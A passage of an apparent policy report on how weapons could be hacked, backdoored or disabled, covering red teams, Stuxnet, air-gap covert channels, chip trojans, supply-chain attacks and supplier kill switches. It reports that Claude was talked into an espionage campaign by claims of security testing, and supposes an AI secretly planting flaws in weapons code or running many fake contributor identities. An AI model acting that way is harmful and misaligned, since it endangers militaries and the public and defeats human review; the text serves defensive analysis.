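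Cyber testing has fared better than most of the office's work. Its cyber assessment programme fell from ten civilian posts to five, but was back to nine by January 2026. Most of the red teams belong to the armed services and other agencies, so they can continue their test attacks. The greater danger is probably that fewer independent people will check whether programmes have fixed the flaws that red teams found. Unfixed flaws were already a problem in GAO's 2018 review. Even before the cuts, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025) reported that the testers lacked the tools and expertise to test weapons against new technologies, including AI.

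### What changes when the attacker is an AI

Nearly all the attackers in these tests were small teams of people with little time. An AI attacker could run many copies of itself, set each to work on a different system, and keep them there for months. GAO thought the tests had missed flaws, mainly because the testers had less time than a determined enemy would. AI makes long attacks much easier to sustain.

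In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes a spying campaign that used its model Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group convinced Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests, then used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

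Models have improved a great deal since that campaign. Neither the campaign nor the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved a weapon, and there seems to be no public test in which a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, attacked a weapon in service. The Pentagon has begun to prepare for such tests. In October 2024 DOT&E took part in an event that pitted AI attack tools against AI defence tools, but its latest report still lists AI-based attack among the areas where its cyber testers need more expertise.

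Discovering new flaws used to require the money and skilled staff of the middle tiers on the Defense Science Board's six-tier scale, but AI now lets smaller groups do it. Red teams took over weapons using known flaws and default passwords, so an AI that also finds new flaws should do at least as well against the same defences. AI is likely to change the top tiers less, because attackers at that level may need to bribe an engineer, tamper with a chip in a factory or walk into a guarded building, and software needs human help for all of these.

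Defenders also need to respond quickly. After Eligible Receiver, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the government made decisions too slowly to respond to the attacks, even though the attackers were people making phone calls and searching through bins. An AI could move through a network in minutes, so a human operator who takes an hour to decide whether an alarm is genuine might be too late to stop it. The Marine officer's solution, unplugging the server, would still work if someone thought of it in time.

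Defenders can use the same models. An AI could read all the logs that operators in GAO's review ignored, and it would not start ignoring an alarm because it was always red. It can also search for flaws before an attacker finds them. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and correctly patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

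Defenders can have an AI search a weapon's full source code and design documents for flaws before the weapon enters service, which gives them an advantage over an attacker, who would first have to steal this material. But an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to find and repair nearly all of them. Repairs also take longer on a weapon than on a website, because defenders have to test the new software to make sure it doesn't break anything else, then install it on every ship or aircraft, some of which may be at sea or at war.

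AI will therefore help defenders most where system owners can act on the flaws it finds. The contractor that corrected only one of 20 flaws already knew about the other 19, so finding more would not have helped.

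## Does disconnection from the internet keep attackers out?

Much of the advantage an AI attacker would have over a red team depends on a connection to the target. For example, an AI can try thousands of passwords, or leave a copy of itself running for months, only on a computer it can reach. An air gap stops it from reaching that computer over the internet, but gives much less protection against attacks that arrive through the files, equipment and people a system's owners bring inside.

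Weapons disconnected from the internet still need data from outside. Their software, maps and target lists need updating, and technicians plug in maintenance computers to find faults. Contractors and staff also carry data between networks on memory sticks and discs, which is why the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in 2018 that attackers could reach even isolated weapons. According to GAO, a weapon with no network connection of its own may also rely on an electrical system that connects to the internet. Drones that take orders by radio must receive outside signals, so encryption protects them from false orders far more than disconnection from the internet does.

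### Agent.btz

In October 2008 an NSA analyst noticed a program trying to send coded messages out of the US military's classified networks. The program, agent.btz, copied itself onto any memory stick in an infected computer, and from the stick onto the next computer. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reports that it had infected SIPRNet, which carries secret material, and a second network for top-secret intelligence. The military keeps both networks separate from the public internet.

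Nobody knows exactly how the program got in. Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency in *Defending a New Domain* (2010), and wrote that someone had put an infected memory stick into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. One of Nakashima's sources was fairly confident that somebody had used a stick on a public computer, perhaps in an Afghan internet café, and then on a classified one. Investigators collected thousands of sticks without finding the one that started the infection. Officials suspected Russia, which denied involvement. But the program had been circulating on the internet for months, and some former officials doubted that its makers had aimed it at the US military. Lynn admitted to reporters that it wasn't very sophisticated, according to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010).

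Agent.btz easily entered networks disconnected from the internet but seems to have achieved little there. To steal anything, it needed instructions from a master computer on which files to take and how to send them, and officials found no evidence that it ever reached one. Its requests for instructions led to its detection and gave the NSA a way to control it. Within a day of alerting the agency's director, the analysts had tested a program that answered the requests with an order to shut down.

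Cleaning the infected computers took nearly 14 months, according to Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack*. The military called this effort Operation Buckshot Yankee. It included a worldwide ban on memory sticks in the Pentagon's networks, which annoyed officers in the field who used them to move combat imagery. The Pentagon later lifted part of the ban.

### Stuxnet

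Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, did far more damage behind an air gap. It targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. Small industrial computers controlled the centrifuges, and engineers programmed those computers from Windows machines that had no internet connection.

Symantec, an American security company, found in its *Stuxnet Dossier* that the attackers had infected five organisations with a presence in Iran, in several waves between June 2009 and May 2010. A contractor or an insider probably carried the program in, perhaps unknowingly and perhaps on a removable drive. It then spread through local networks and used removable drives to reach the engineers' programming computers, from which it rewrote the instructions in the industrial computers. The program may also have got in by other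 routes. A Dutch newspaper reported in 2024 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had installed an infected water pump at Natanz, according to SecurityWeek, which adds that the engineer may not have known exactly what the pump was for.

iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* describes the timetable that the new instructions followed. Stuxnet first watched the machines for 13 days. Then it raised the frequency of the current driving the motors to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, above the usual limit of 1,064. It returned the motors to normal for at least 27 days, slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes, and later started again. Meanwhile, it showed operators a loop of normal readings, according to Encyclopedia.pub, an online encyclopedia. Symantec found that engineers who inspected the industrial computers would not have seen the altered code either.

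In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) treated Stuxnet as only a possible cause, because this model often broke anyway. By February 2011 they were more confident that Stuxnet was responsible, but Dawn reported in *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) that the plant had 9,000 centrifuges and that Iran went on stockpiling enriched uranium. Researchers found Stuxnet through a faulty computer rather than the broken centrifuges. In June 2010, a year after the first wave of the attack, Sergey Ulasen, a security researcher in Belarus, read a report that a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting (Zetter 2011).

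Stuxnet came closer to capture than any published red-team test, because the machines followed the attackers' instructions while their owners believed they were still in control. But the attackers used their control only to break the machines.

### One crossing or a continuing channel

Centrifuges stay in one place and run the same way for months, so Stuxnet's makers could write the whole plan into the program beforehand, and it could work without further instructions. They needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its equipment to practise on, and Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers had worked for about six months. A similar program would have to cross the gap into a military network only once. It could then wait for a date or an event before shutting down the radars or firing a loaded battery at whatever was flying nearby.

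An attacker who wanted to direct a force would need ongoing two-way communication with it. Enemies move, ammunition runs out and crews disconnect equipment, so an attacker trying to hold a city with captured drones would need to receive reports from them and send new orders, probably for weeks. If messages can cross the gap only on a memory stick, each exchange has to wait until someone carries one across. Stuxnet's makers did send in new versions, which took between 12 hours and 28 days to infect a first computer at a target organisation, with a median of 26 days, according to the program's own time stamps. That was fast enough for sabotage but would be too slow for directing a battle.

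Spies have had the same difficulty. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared the 17 known sets of tools for attacking isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives. About half could only carry stolen data out, so the attackers had no way to send new orders. Most of the others accepted just a few commands, such as copying certain kinds of file. The survey covers only tools that somebody caught, several of them after years of use, and security companies don't receive infection reports from isolated networks, so better tools may well exist. The method still works for spying. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, a group called GoldenJackal stole data from isolated European government systems at least three times.

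An AI might need a channel to the outside less than a human attacker would. Stuxnet's makers had to predict what their program would find, whereas a program containing a language model could examine the network and make a new plan. Small models fit on a memory stick, but the most capable ones need racks of specialised chips, which an isolated network is unlikely to have unless its owners already run AI there. A copy of the AI on an isolated network might direct the forces that network reaches, but it would be cut off from copies at other bases and could coordinate with them only through a plan made in advance.

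### Signals that leak across the gap

Researchers have found many ways to send data across an air gap without a memory stick. A computer gives off heat, light, sound and radio waves, and malware can vary these to encode data. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) made a computer's memory chips emit radio signals. *LED-it-GO* (2017) blinked the light on a hard drive. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) switched USB devices on and off so that the charging symbol on a connected phone carried the message.

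Sending orders into a disconnected device is harder than getting data out, and fewer people have studied it. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, showed that the wiring on an ordinary circuit board can act as an aerial, even in a device with no radio. They tested 14 devices, including a drone, and all of them picked up radio signals. On one board, software decoded 1,000 bits per second from a transmitter 20 metres away, and it also worked without a direct line of sight.

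The last column of the table shows how long each method would take to send a 100-character message, or 800 bits.

| Signal | Direction | Bits per second | Range | Time for 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between two computers, in *LED-it-GO*'s survey of methods | Both ways | 1 to 8 per hour | 40 cm | 4 to 33 days |
| USB power, Choi and colleagues | Out | 0.2 to 1 | A connected phone, or a device in view | 13 to 67 minutes |
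| Radio from memory chips, Guri | Out | Up to 1,000 | 3 m at full speed, 7 m when slower | About 1 second |
| Hard-drive light, *LED-it-GO* | Out | Up to 4,000 | In view of the light | Under 1 second |
| Radio into a circuit board, Staat and colleagues | In | 1,000 | 20 m | About 1 second |

The faster methods could easily carry orders, which are short. Reports are harder to send, since even a modest video feed needs about a million bits per second, 250 times the fastest outbound rate in the table. Distance is probably a greater obstacle, because a receiver has to be within a few metres of the computer, or a transmitter within a few tens of metres. An AI would need a human helper or a robot to place the device, and to direct units at 50 bases, it would need a helper or robot at each.

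All these methods also require malware to be on the isolated computer already. Guri (2018) states this assumption in a conference talk, and Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker already has administrator rights. So the signals don't get an attacker across the gap the first time. After one crossing, they could provide a continuing channel, which would let attackers choose new targets or time their actions to outside events, as Staat and colleagues point out. As of 2021, ESET knew of no publicly confirmed attack that had used such signals.

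### Floppy disks in nuclear communications

Until June 2019, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), part of America's NC3, ran on 8-inch floppy disks. SACCS carries emergency messages from nuclear command centres to the forces, and in a crisis it could carry the president's launch order. Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* reported that the Air Force had switched to solid-state storage. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* reported that the 1970s IBM computer remained in use, so the new storage probably did little to change how easily an outsider could reach the system.

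Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron looked after SACCS, thought its age protected it. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," Rossi said, The Washington Times (2019) reported. An IP address is the number used to direct data to a machine on the internet, and a machine without one can't receive internet traffic. Age probably helped in other ways too. All 17 sets of tools in ESET's survey attacked Windows, and none of them would run on a 1970s IBM. To write tools that would, an attacker would have to find a similar machine to practise on, much as Stuxnet's makers needed a copy of the plant.

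But someone who can reach an old machine and knows how it works can still attack it. Very old equipment also becomes harder to repair as parts run out and the engineers who understand it retire, and an intruder may go unnoticed in a system that keeps few records of its activity. A failure would matter as much as a break-in, because NC3 has to get a genuine order through.

The Pentagon said in 2016 that it would replace SACCS. A modern network could encrypt messages, check who sent them, reroute them when a link fails, and let analysts watch for strange traffic, which is how the NSA found agent.btz. But it could also have weaknesses that SACCS never had. GAO warned in 2004 that building military networks on internet protocols would make information easier to share but expose the Pentagon to the same flaws as every other internet user, letting attackers with limited knowledge do great damage.

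Keeping the successor to SACCS off the internet would help, but SIPRNet, which uses internet protocols, is also air-gapped, and an unsophisticated worm still spread through it in 2008. If the successor uses the same commercial software as other networks, malware written for ordinary office computers might run on it. Someone who broke in could perhaps block or forge messages, although a forged launch order would still have to get past the codes and crews at the other end.

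## Can weapons be compromised before they are delivered?

An attacker who tampers with a weapon during manufacture does not have to cross an air gap later, because the owner will carry the tampered part inside. Public discussion of this danger often treats three separate problems as one. Criminals sell the military counterfeit parts for profit, and these tend to break. Weapons also contain genuine parts from rival countries, which can stop selling them. Finally, a spy agency might deliberately hide a backdoor, or secret way in, inside a chip or a program. Of these problems, only a deliberate backdoor or implant could give an attacker control of a weapon.

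### Counterfeit parts

In a year-long inquiry, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the American defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. The committee traced over 100 of the cases to their source, and more than 70 percent of the parts in those cases came from China. One witness had seen pavements in China covered with components stripped from discarded electronics.

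Some of the parts were in mission computers for THAAD, a missile-defence system. The Missile Defense Agency said that if the parts had failed, the missile would probably have failed too. Others were in cockpit displays for C-27J and C-130J transport aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the manufacturer, L-3, noticed in 2010 that the defect rate of a memory chip had more than tripled, to 27 percent. By then it had installed chips from the suspect batch in more than 400 displays, which might have gone blank in flight. The committee found that a Chinese company that sold L-3 fake memory chips had chosen the 18 test samples itself. The samples passed, and the company then sold L-3 more than ten thousand chips.

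*DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how GAO, the congressional watchdog, set up a fictitious company and ordered 16 military-grade parts online. None was genuine. Twelve had false markings, and the other four had part numbers GAO had invented. GAO chose from the cheapest offers, and its sample was too small to show how common counterfeits are.

The Pentagon began requiring its agencies to report suspect parts in 2013 and its contractors in 2014, but GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* found in 2016 that the Pentagon still had not made clear how it would judge contractors' systems for detecting fakes. Counterfeits have kept reaching the military. The Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024) describes how Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, sold tens of thousands of fake Cisco network devices. Chinese counterfeiters had added pirated software to old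 equipment, along with components that got around Cisco's authenticity checks. The fakes ended up in classified information systems and in equipment supporting F-15 and F-22 fighters and B-52 bombers. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments over eight years, but Aksoy often ordered more from the same supplier.

More recent figures are hard to interpret. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* says the number of suspect parts reported to ERAI, a company that tracks them, fell by 29.1 percent in 2025, although chip sales rose by about a quarter. The fall may reflect fewer fakes or just fewer reports. Manufacturers file just under 6 percent of the reports, according to Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI’s Annual Counterfeit Parts Report*. In May 2026, US Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Hegseth that officials and experts considered counterfeits in the military supply chain a growing concern.

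Counterfeiters want money and have no use for controlling a part after they sell it. But in the Cisco case, strangers altered the software of network devices, and some ended up on classified systems. A spy agency could get altered devices into the supply chain the same way, although it would have little control over where each one went.

### Parts from a rival country

Genuine parts from China present a different risk, because China can stop supplying them. In 2024 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which military electronics need. Most genuine Chinese parts give China no control over the finished weapon. In 2023 and 2024 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, told the Pentagon that it had found Chinese magnets in some of the aircraft. Production stopped for months while the company looked for other suppliers, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025). The magnets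 have no software and cannot receive commands, and the Pentagon concluded that they posed no safety risk.

Officials visiting the F-35 assembly line also found robotic arms from a German manufacturer that now has a Chinese owner. These were a more plausible route for an attack because they were connected to the internet. An investigation found cybersecurity concerns, and Lockheed Martin disconnected the robots.

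The Pentagon does not know where many of its parts come from. Its main procurement database lists the United States as the origin of about 96 percent of the goods it buys, by value, but doesn't record where the components inside them were made. Officials know the origin of the top two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the F-35's 40,000 parts, but estimate that they have this information for less than 10 percent of all the companies that supply components and raw materials for those parts. The Pentagon also estimates that 88 percent of the world's chip production takes place outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China. Long supply chains give more people a chance to alter a chip, though a foreign chip has not necessarily been tampered with. Some suppliers also keep control of their products after delivery openly and lawfully, without a secret implant.

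### How a chip could hide a backdoor

A malicious circuit has a trigger, which detects a rare event, and a payload, which acts when the event happens. Until then the chip works normally, so it passes its tests. Suppose the event is the appearance of one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

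In 2008 King, Tucek and colleagues altered the design of an open-source processor and ran it on a development board, as described in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*. They added 1,341 logic gates, the basic parts of a digital circuit, increasing the total by only 0.08 percent. When the attacker sent a specially written network message, the processor loaded hidden instructions from it before the operating system discarded it. The attacker could then log in to any account. The University of Illinois' *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware* says the attack would take a lot of work in the real world but would be virtually undetectable.

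*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) showed that someone at the factory could add a backdoor to a chip after the designers had finished and checked their work. The backdoor is a tiny circuit, placed in an empty space on the chip, with a capacitor that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches on or off, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then slowly leaks away. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays almost empty. A program written to switch it rapidly fills the capacitor, and the circuit then gives that program full control of the processor. The researchers had the chip made, and the attack worked. None of the ordinary programs they ran on it activated the circuit.

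Inspection might find such a circuit, but it is slow. According to Yang and colleagues, inspectors have to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope to detect the subtlest tampering. This destroys the chip, so they can only check samples. Buyers learn very little from these samples if they let the supplier choose them, as L-3's distributor did.

The attacker also has to deliver the trigger. King and colleagues did this by sending a network message, and Yang and colleagues by running a program on the chip. On a weapon with no network connection, the trigger would have to be something else that reaches the chip, such as a radio signal or a date. A date is enough to make a missile fail, but to send the missile to a different target, the implant would have to work with the missile's own software and get the new target from somewhere. Malicious chips are therefore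 much better suited to disabling weapons than to capturing them. The main exception is probably a chip that handles a weapon's communications, because it already receives outside messages.

### Two disputed discoveries

Spies have altered equipment before it reached its users. King and colleagues mention typewriters for the US embassy in Moscow that Russian agents modified to copy whatever the staff typed. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a malicious circuit in a weapon's chips, but people often cite two stories as evidence of hardware backdoors.

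In May 2012 a draft paper by Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs became public by accident. It described a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a "military grade" chip from the American company Microsemi. The researchers had extracted a secret key that let them disable or reprogram the chip. Microsemi said at first that it could not "confirm or deny" this, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. In a fuller reply, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), Microsemi said that the key opened an internal test facility, that it disabled this facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter it without the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that one key worked on the whole family of chips and that they could extract the passcode as well.

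Many news stories blamed China for the backdoor. Skorobogatov says in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the researchers never did, and that Microsemi later confirmed to them that the backdoor was the factory's test interface. The chip therefore seems to have had a real weakness that no software update could remove, but there is no evidence of sabotage. The published attack also relied on physical access to the chip. The researchers had a reason to stress the danger, because they were seeking funding for their scanning technology at the time.

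In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server circuit boards from the American company Supermicro, opening a backdoor into some 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro (2018) replied that it had never found such a chip or heard of one from a customer. Apple and Amazon also denied the story. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its reporting. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought such an attack was plausible but did not believe this one had happened, because somebody would have produced a photo of the chip by then and there are easier ways to plant a backdoor. The story is weak evidence until someone produces one of the chips.

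### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, most of them held by members of Hezbollah, an armed group backed by Iran. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, a Reuters investigation published by The Times of Israel. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, later said he had approved the pager operation, according to L'Orient Today's *Ex-Mossad agents detail how they built and sold explosive pagers to Hezbollah*.

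Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, made the pagers itself. Two former agents say in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots* that Mossad began work on the walkie-talkies more than ten years before the attack and on the pagers in 2022. Mossad set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, and licensed the brand of a Taiwanese company whose pagers Hezbollah already bought. It hired the saleswoman Hezbollah already dealt with, who did not know she was working for Mossad. Reuters also found online shops and forum posts that seemed to have been faked so that a buyer who looked up the product would find something.

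Each pager's battery contained six grams of plastic explosive and a detonator with no metal in it. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport scanners, which detected nothing. At some point the group noticed that the batteries were running down too fast, but it was still handing out pagers hours before they exploded.

This is the clearest known case of a supply chain turned into a weapon. It took years of work, front companies and physical control of the factory. Mossad could reach the devices easily because pagers are built to receive signals from outside. But the pagers could only explode, and only once. "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that," one of the agents told CBS. They could not track the people carrying them or give Israel control over Hezbollah's rockets. Mossad may not have chosen the date freely, because it acted after hints that Hezbollah was growing suspicious.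 An AI that wanted to copy the plot would need people to handle the explosives and run the factory.

### Tampering with software

An attacker can tamper with software from anywhere, without needing a factory. In 2019, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence broke into the systems that the company SolarWinds used to build its network-management software. In early 2020 they put a backdoor into the software's updates, which SolarWinds then signed as genuine and sent out. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

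Another attacker, using the name Jia Tan, gained access by spending more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression tool in many versions of the Linux operating system. The tool's overworked maintainer gave Jia Tan some control over it, and Jia Tan then added a backdoor. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to the backdoor before most systems had installed the affected version.

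Neither attack was aimed at weapons, but weapons depend on the same kinds of software. Several of the weapons GAO reviewed in 2018 used commercial or open-source programs. The contractors that write the rest of the software also use outside libraries and development tools, any of which could introduce a flaw.

### What an AI could add

Jia Tan's method suits an AI because it requires only patience, good code and polite messages. A person can keep up a few false identities, but an AI could run hundreds and wait years for one to gain a maintainer's trust.

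An AI that already writes code for a defence contractor could plant a flaw in a weapon without needing a false identity. If the flaw looked like an ordinary programming mistake, even someone who found it might not suspect sabotage. The AI might do this because someone had trained a hidden loyalty into it. The risk is greatest where one model writes the code and the tests and also reviews the result, because that model is then a single point of failure. There seems to be no public figure for how much of the code in American weapons is now written by AI.

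A compromised development tool could do even more damage. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described one that secretly inserted a backdoor into another program. The backdoor didn't appear in that program's source code, so programmers could read every line without finding it. An AI that lays out chips could tamper with them in a similar way. Yang and colleagues note that it is easier to insert a malicious circuit at the layout stage than at the factory, where the attacker knows less about the design and has less freedom to change it.

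The Pentagon buys some of its chips from accredited suppliers. According to GAO, one Pentagon agency spent over $400 million in five years on a specific type of microcircuit that such suppliers made in American factories. A trusted factory protects against tampering on the production line, but not against a design that was compromised before it arrived, because the factory makes whatever the design specifies.

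Independent checks address that problem better. Two teams can build a program from the same source code with different tools and compare the results, which would expose most compilers like Thompson's. A contractor can also have a model from a different developer review AI-written code. Buying from several suppliers limits how much of a force one backdoor can reach, but it also means more companies to check. It helps much less if the suppliers all use the same library or AI.

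Another obstacle is that a large weapon can take a decade or more to go from design to service. A backdoor that an AI planted early on would have to survive every later update, and the AI would still need a way to send the trigger years afterwards, when the model might no longer be running. Software updates shorten the wait because they can bring new code to old weapons. The wait is shorter still for cheap drones, which armies replace within months. Manufacturers build these drones largely from commercial parts, so a backdoor in widely used flight-control software might reach thousands of them within a year, though most would still be in storage.

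## Can suppliers disable or control weapons already in service?

A supplier can keep some power over a weapon it has sold, even without a secret backdoor. Modern weapons need continuing support, such as satellite links, new software and spare parts, and the supplier can openly stop providing it. Withholding this support can ground an air force or cut off an army's communications, but it rarely lets the supplier fire anything.

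### What a supplier can withhold

Suppliers can disable a weapon fastest when it relies on a network they run. If a drone's video and steering signals pass through a company's satellites, the company can cut them off within minutes.

Withholding cryptographic keys disables equipment more slowly. Military radios and the devices that identify friendly aircraft use secret keys that expire on a schedule. An owner who stops receiving new keys still has the radios but soon can't use them on the shared network.

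A combat aircraft's computers use mission data to recognise enemy radars and missiles by their signals. If the data isn't updated, the aircraft flies as well as before but gradually becomes worse at spotting threats. Old software also keeps running, but its flaws remain and it may not work with newer weapons.

Cutting off spare parts can take a long time to ground a whole fleet. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's 79 F-14 fighters. Many soon couldn't fly, but Iran kept some in service for more than 40 years by stripping others for parts, copying parts and buying them on the black market.

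A licence restricts only an owner who obeys it, so it would not stop someone who stole the weapons. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine. Germany had the ammunition and could have sent it anyway, but it kept to the agreement.

Withholding any of these things is denial, which stops a weapon working or makes it work less well. Keys and software updates can sometimes also give control. Someone with the right keys can send messages that receivers accept as genuine. A weapon that accepts software signed by its maker will run whatever the maker signs, just as SolarWinds' customers ran signed updates that hackers had altered. The times in the table are rough because they depend on the owner's stocks.

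| What the supplier provides | When the owner would feel a cut-off | What else the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Within minutes | Locate users; perhaps alter orders that users haven't encrypted |
| Cryptographic keys | Days to weeks | Send false messages that look genuine |
| Mission data | Weeks to months | Mislead the crew with false data |
| Spare parts | Weeks to months, longer with large stocks | Supply faulty parts |
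| Software updates | Months to years | Change how the weapon behaves |
| Licences | At once, if the owner obeys | Nothing |

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's forces have depended on it to communicate, fly drones and direct artillery since the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive naval drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, expecting them to have a Starlink connection. Coverage near the coast had never been on, and Elon Musk refused an emergency request to enable it, which stopped the attack. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had coverage switched off, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore, but Isaacson later corrected the claim that coverage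 had been switched off.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had gone further in late September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said he told staff to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least 100 terminals lost their connection. Soldiers lost contact with each other, drones stopped sending video and artillery units had trouble aiming. A Ukrainian official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine later took the town. A SpaceX spokesperson suggested that the report was inaccurate but identified no errors, and pointed to an earlier statement that the company was fully committed to serving Ukraine.

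The day before Reuters published its report, an internal software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the service had failed along the entire front. Someone who controlled the same software could presumably cause such an outage deliberately.

Russian troops had also been using Starlink terminals bought through other countries, and had begun fitting them to attack drones. In early 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry first restricted terminals that were moving fast, then blocked every terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list. Ukrainian officials said this badly disrupted Russian communications. It also cut off some Ukrainian units that hadn't registered in time.

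SpaceX could therefore choose which army had a connection, terminal by terminal, and so influence a battle without owning any of the weapons in it. But it could not order a Ukrainian drone to turn round. SpaceX carries the pilot's commands and can block them, but it can't forge new ones if the pilot's equipment encrypts and authenticates its commands.

### The intelligence pause and the F-35

In March 2025 the United States showed that it could also withhold information. After Trump and Zelensky argued publicly at the White House, it paused weapons deliveries to Ukraine and then, around 5 March, intelligence sharing. It also suspended Ukraine's access to US-funded commercial satellite images. It lifted the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire.

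Ukraine's rocket launchers worked as they had before, but their crews had less help finding distant targets, and cities risked getting less warning of missile attacks. The same week, Russia retook much of the territory that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. The pause probably made this easier, but Ukrainian supply lines there were already under heavy attack, so it is hard to judge how much the pause contributed.

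The pause alarmed European countries that had bought the American F-35 fighter. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper Bild that talk of a "kill switch" in the aircraft was more than a rumour. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there was no such switch. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also denied that anyone could block the jets remotely. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said buyers could not simply take the Americans' word for it, and that the United States could disable the planes anyway by withholding spare parts.

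Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch in the F-35, though public tests can't rule one out. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the Pentagon testing office's review of the programme, records that testers ran only three of the nine cyber tests planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because the test team had lost staff. The aircraft available for these tests had been permanently grounded. But a secret switch would also endanger the United States, which flies more F-35s than anyone else, because an enemy who found it might be able to ground the whole fleet.

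Jarlov's point about parts is stronger than the rumour. Most buyers get their mission data from laboratories in the United States, draw spare parts from a shared pool that the Pentagon controls, and use American software to manage maintenance. Israel is the main exception, because it negotiated the right to install its own systems and do much of its own maintenance. A buyer that lost all this support could keep flying at first, but within weeks or months it would probably have to strip some jets to repair others.

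Withholding software updates would take longer to have an effect. DOT&E found that an F-35 software version due in March 2023 had still not reached ordinary squadrons by the end of September 2025, and that no new combat capability entered service in fiscal 2025. Older F-35s kept flying with the software they had. On the newest jets, the programme had switched off some combat functions that older jets already had, in order to stabilise the new computers. None of the newest jets delivered to American forces was ready for combat, even though the supplier had no hostile purpose.

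A kill switch would matter mainly for its speed. It could ground a fleet in the first hour of a war, whereas a country with a good stock of spare parts might fight for weeks after its supplier cut it off.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two American courts considered whether the supplier of an AI model keeps similar control over the military that uses it. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law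 did not anticipate how AI would change surveillance.

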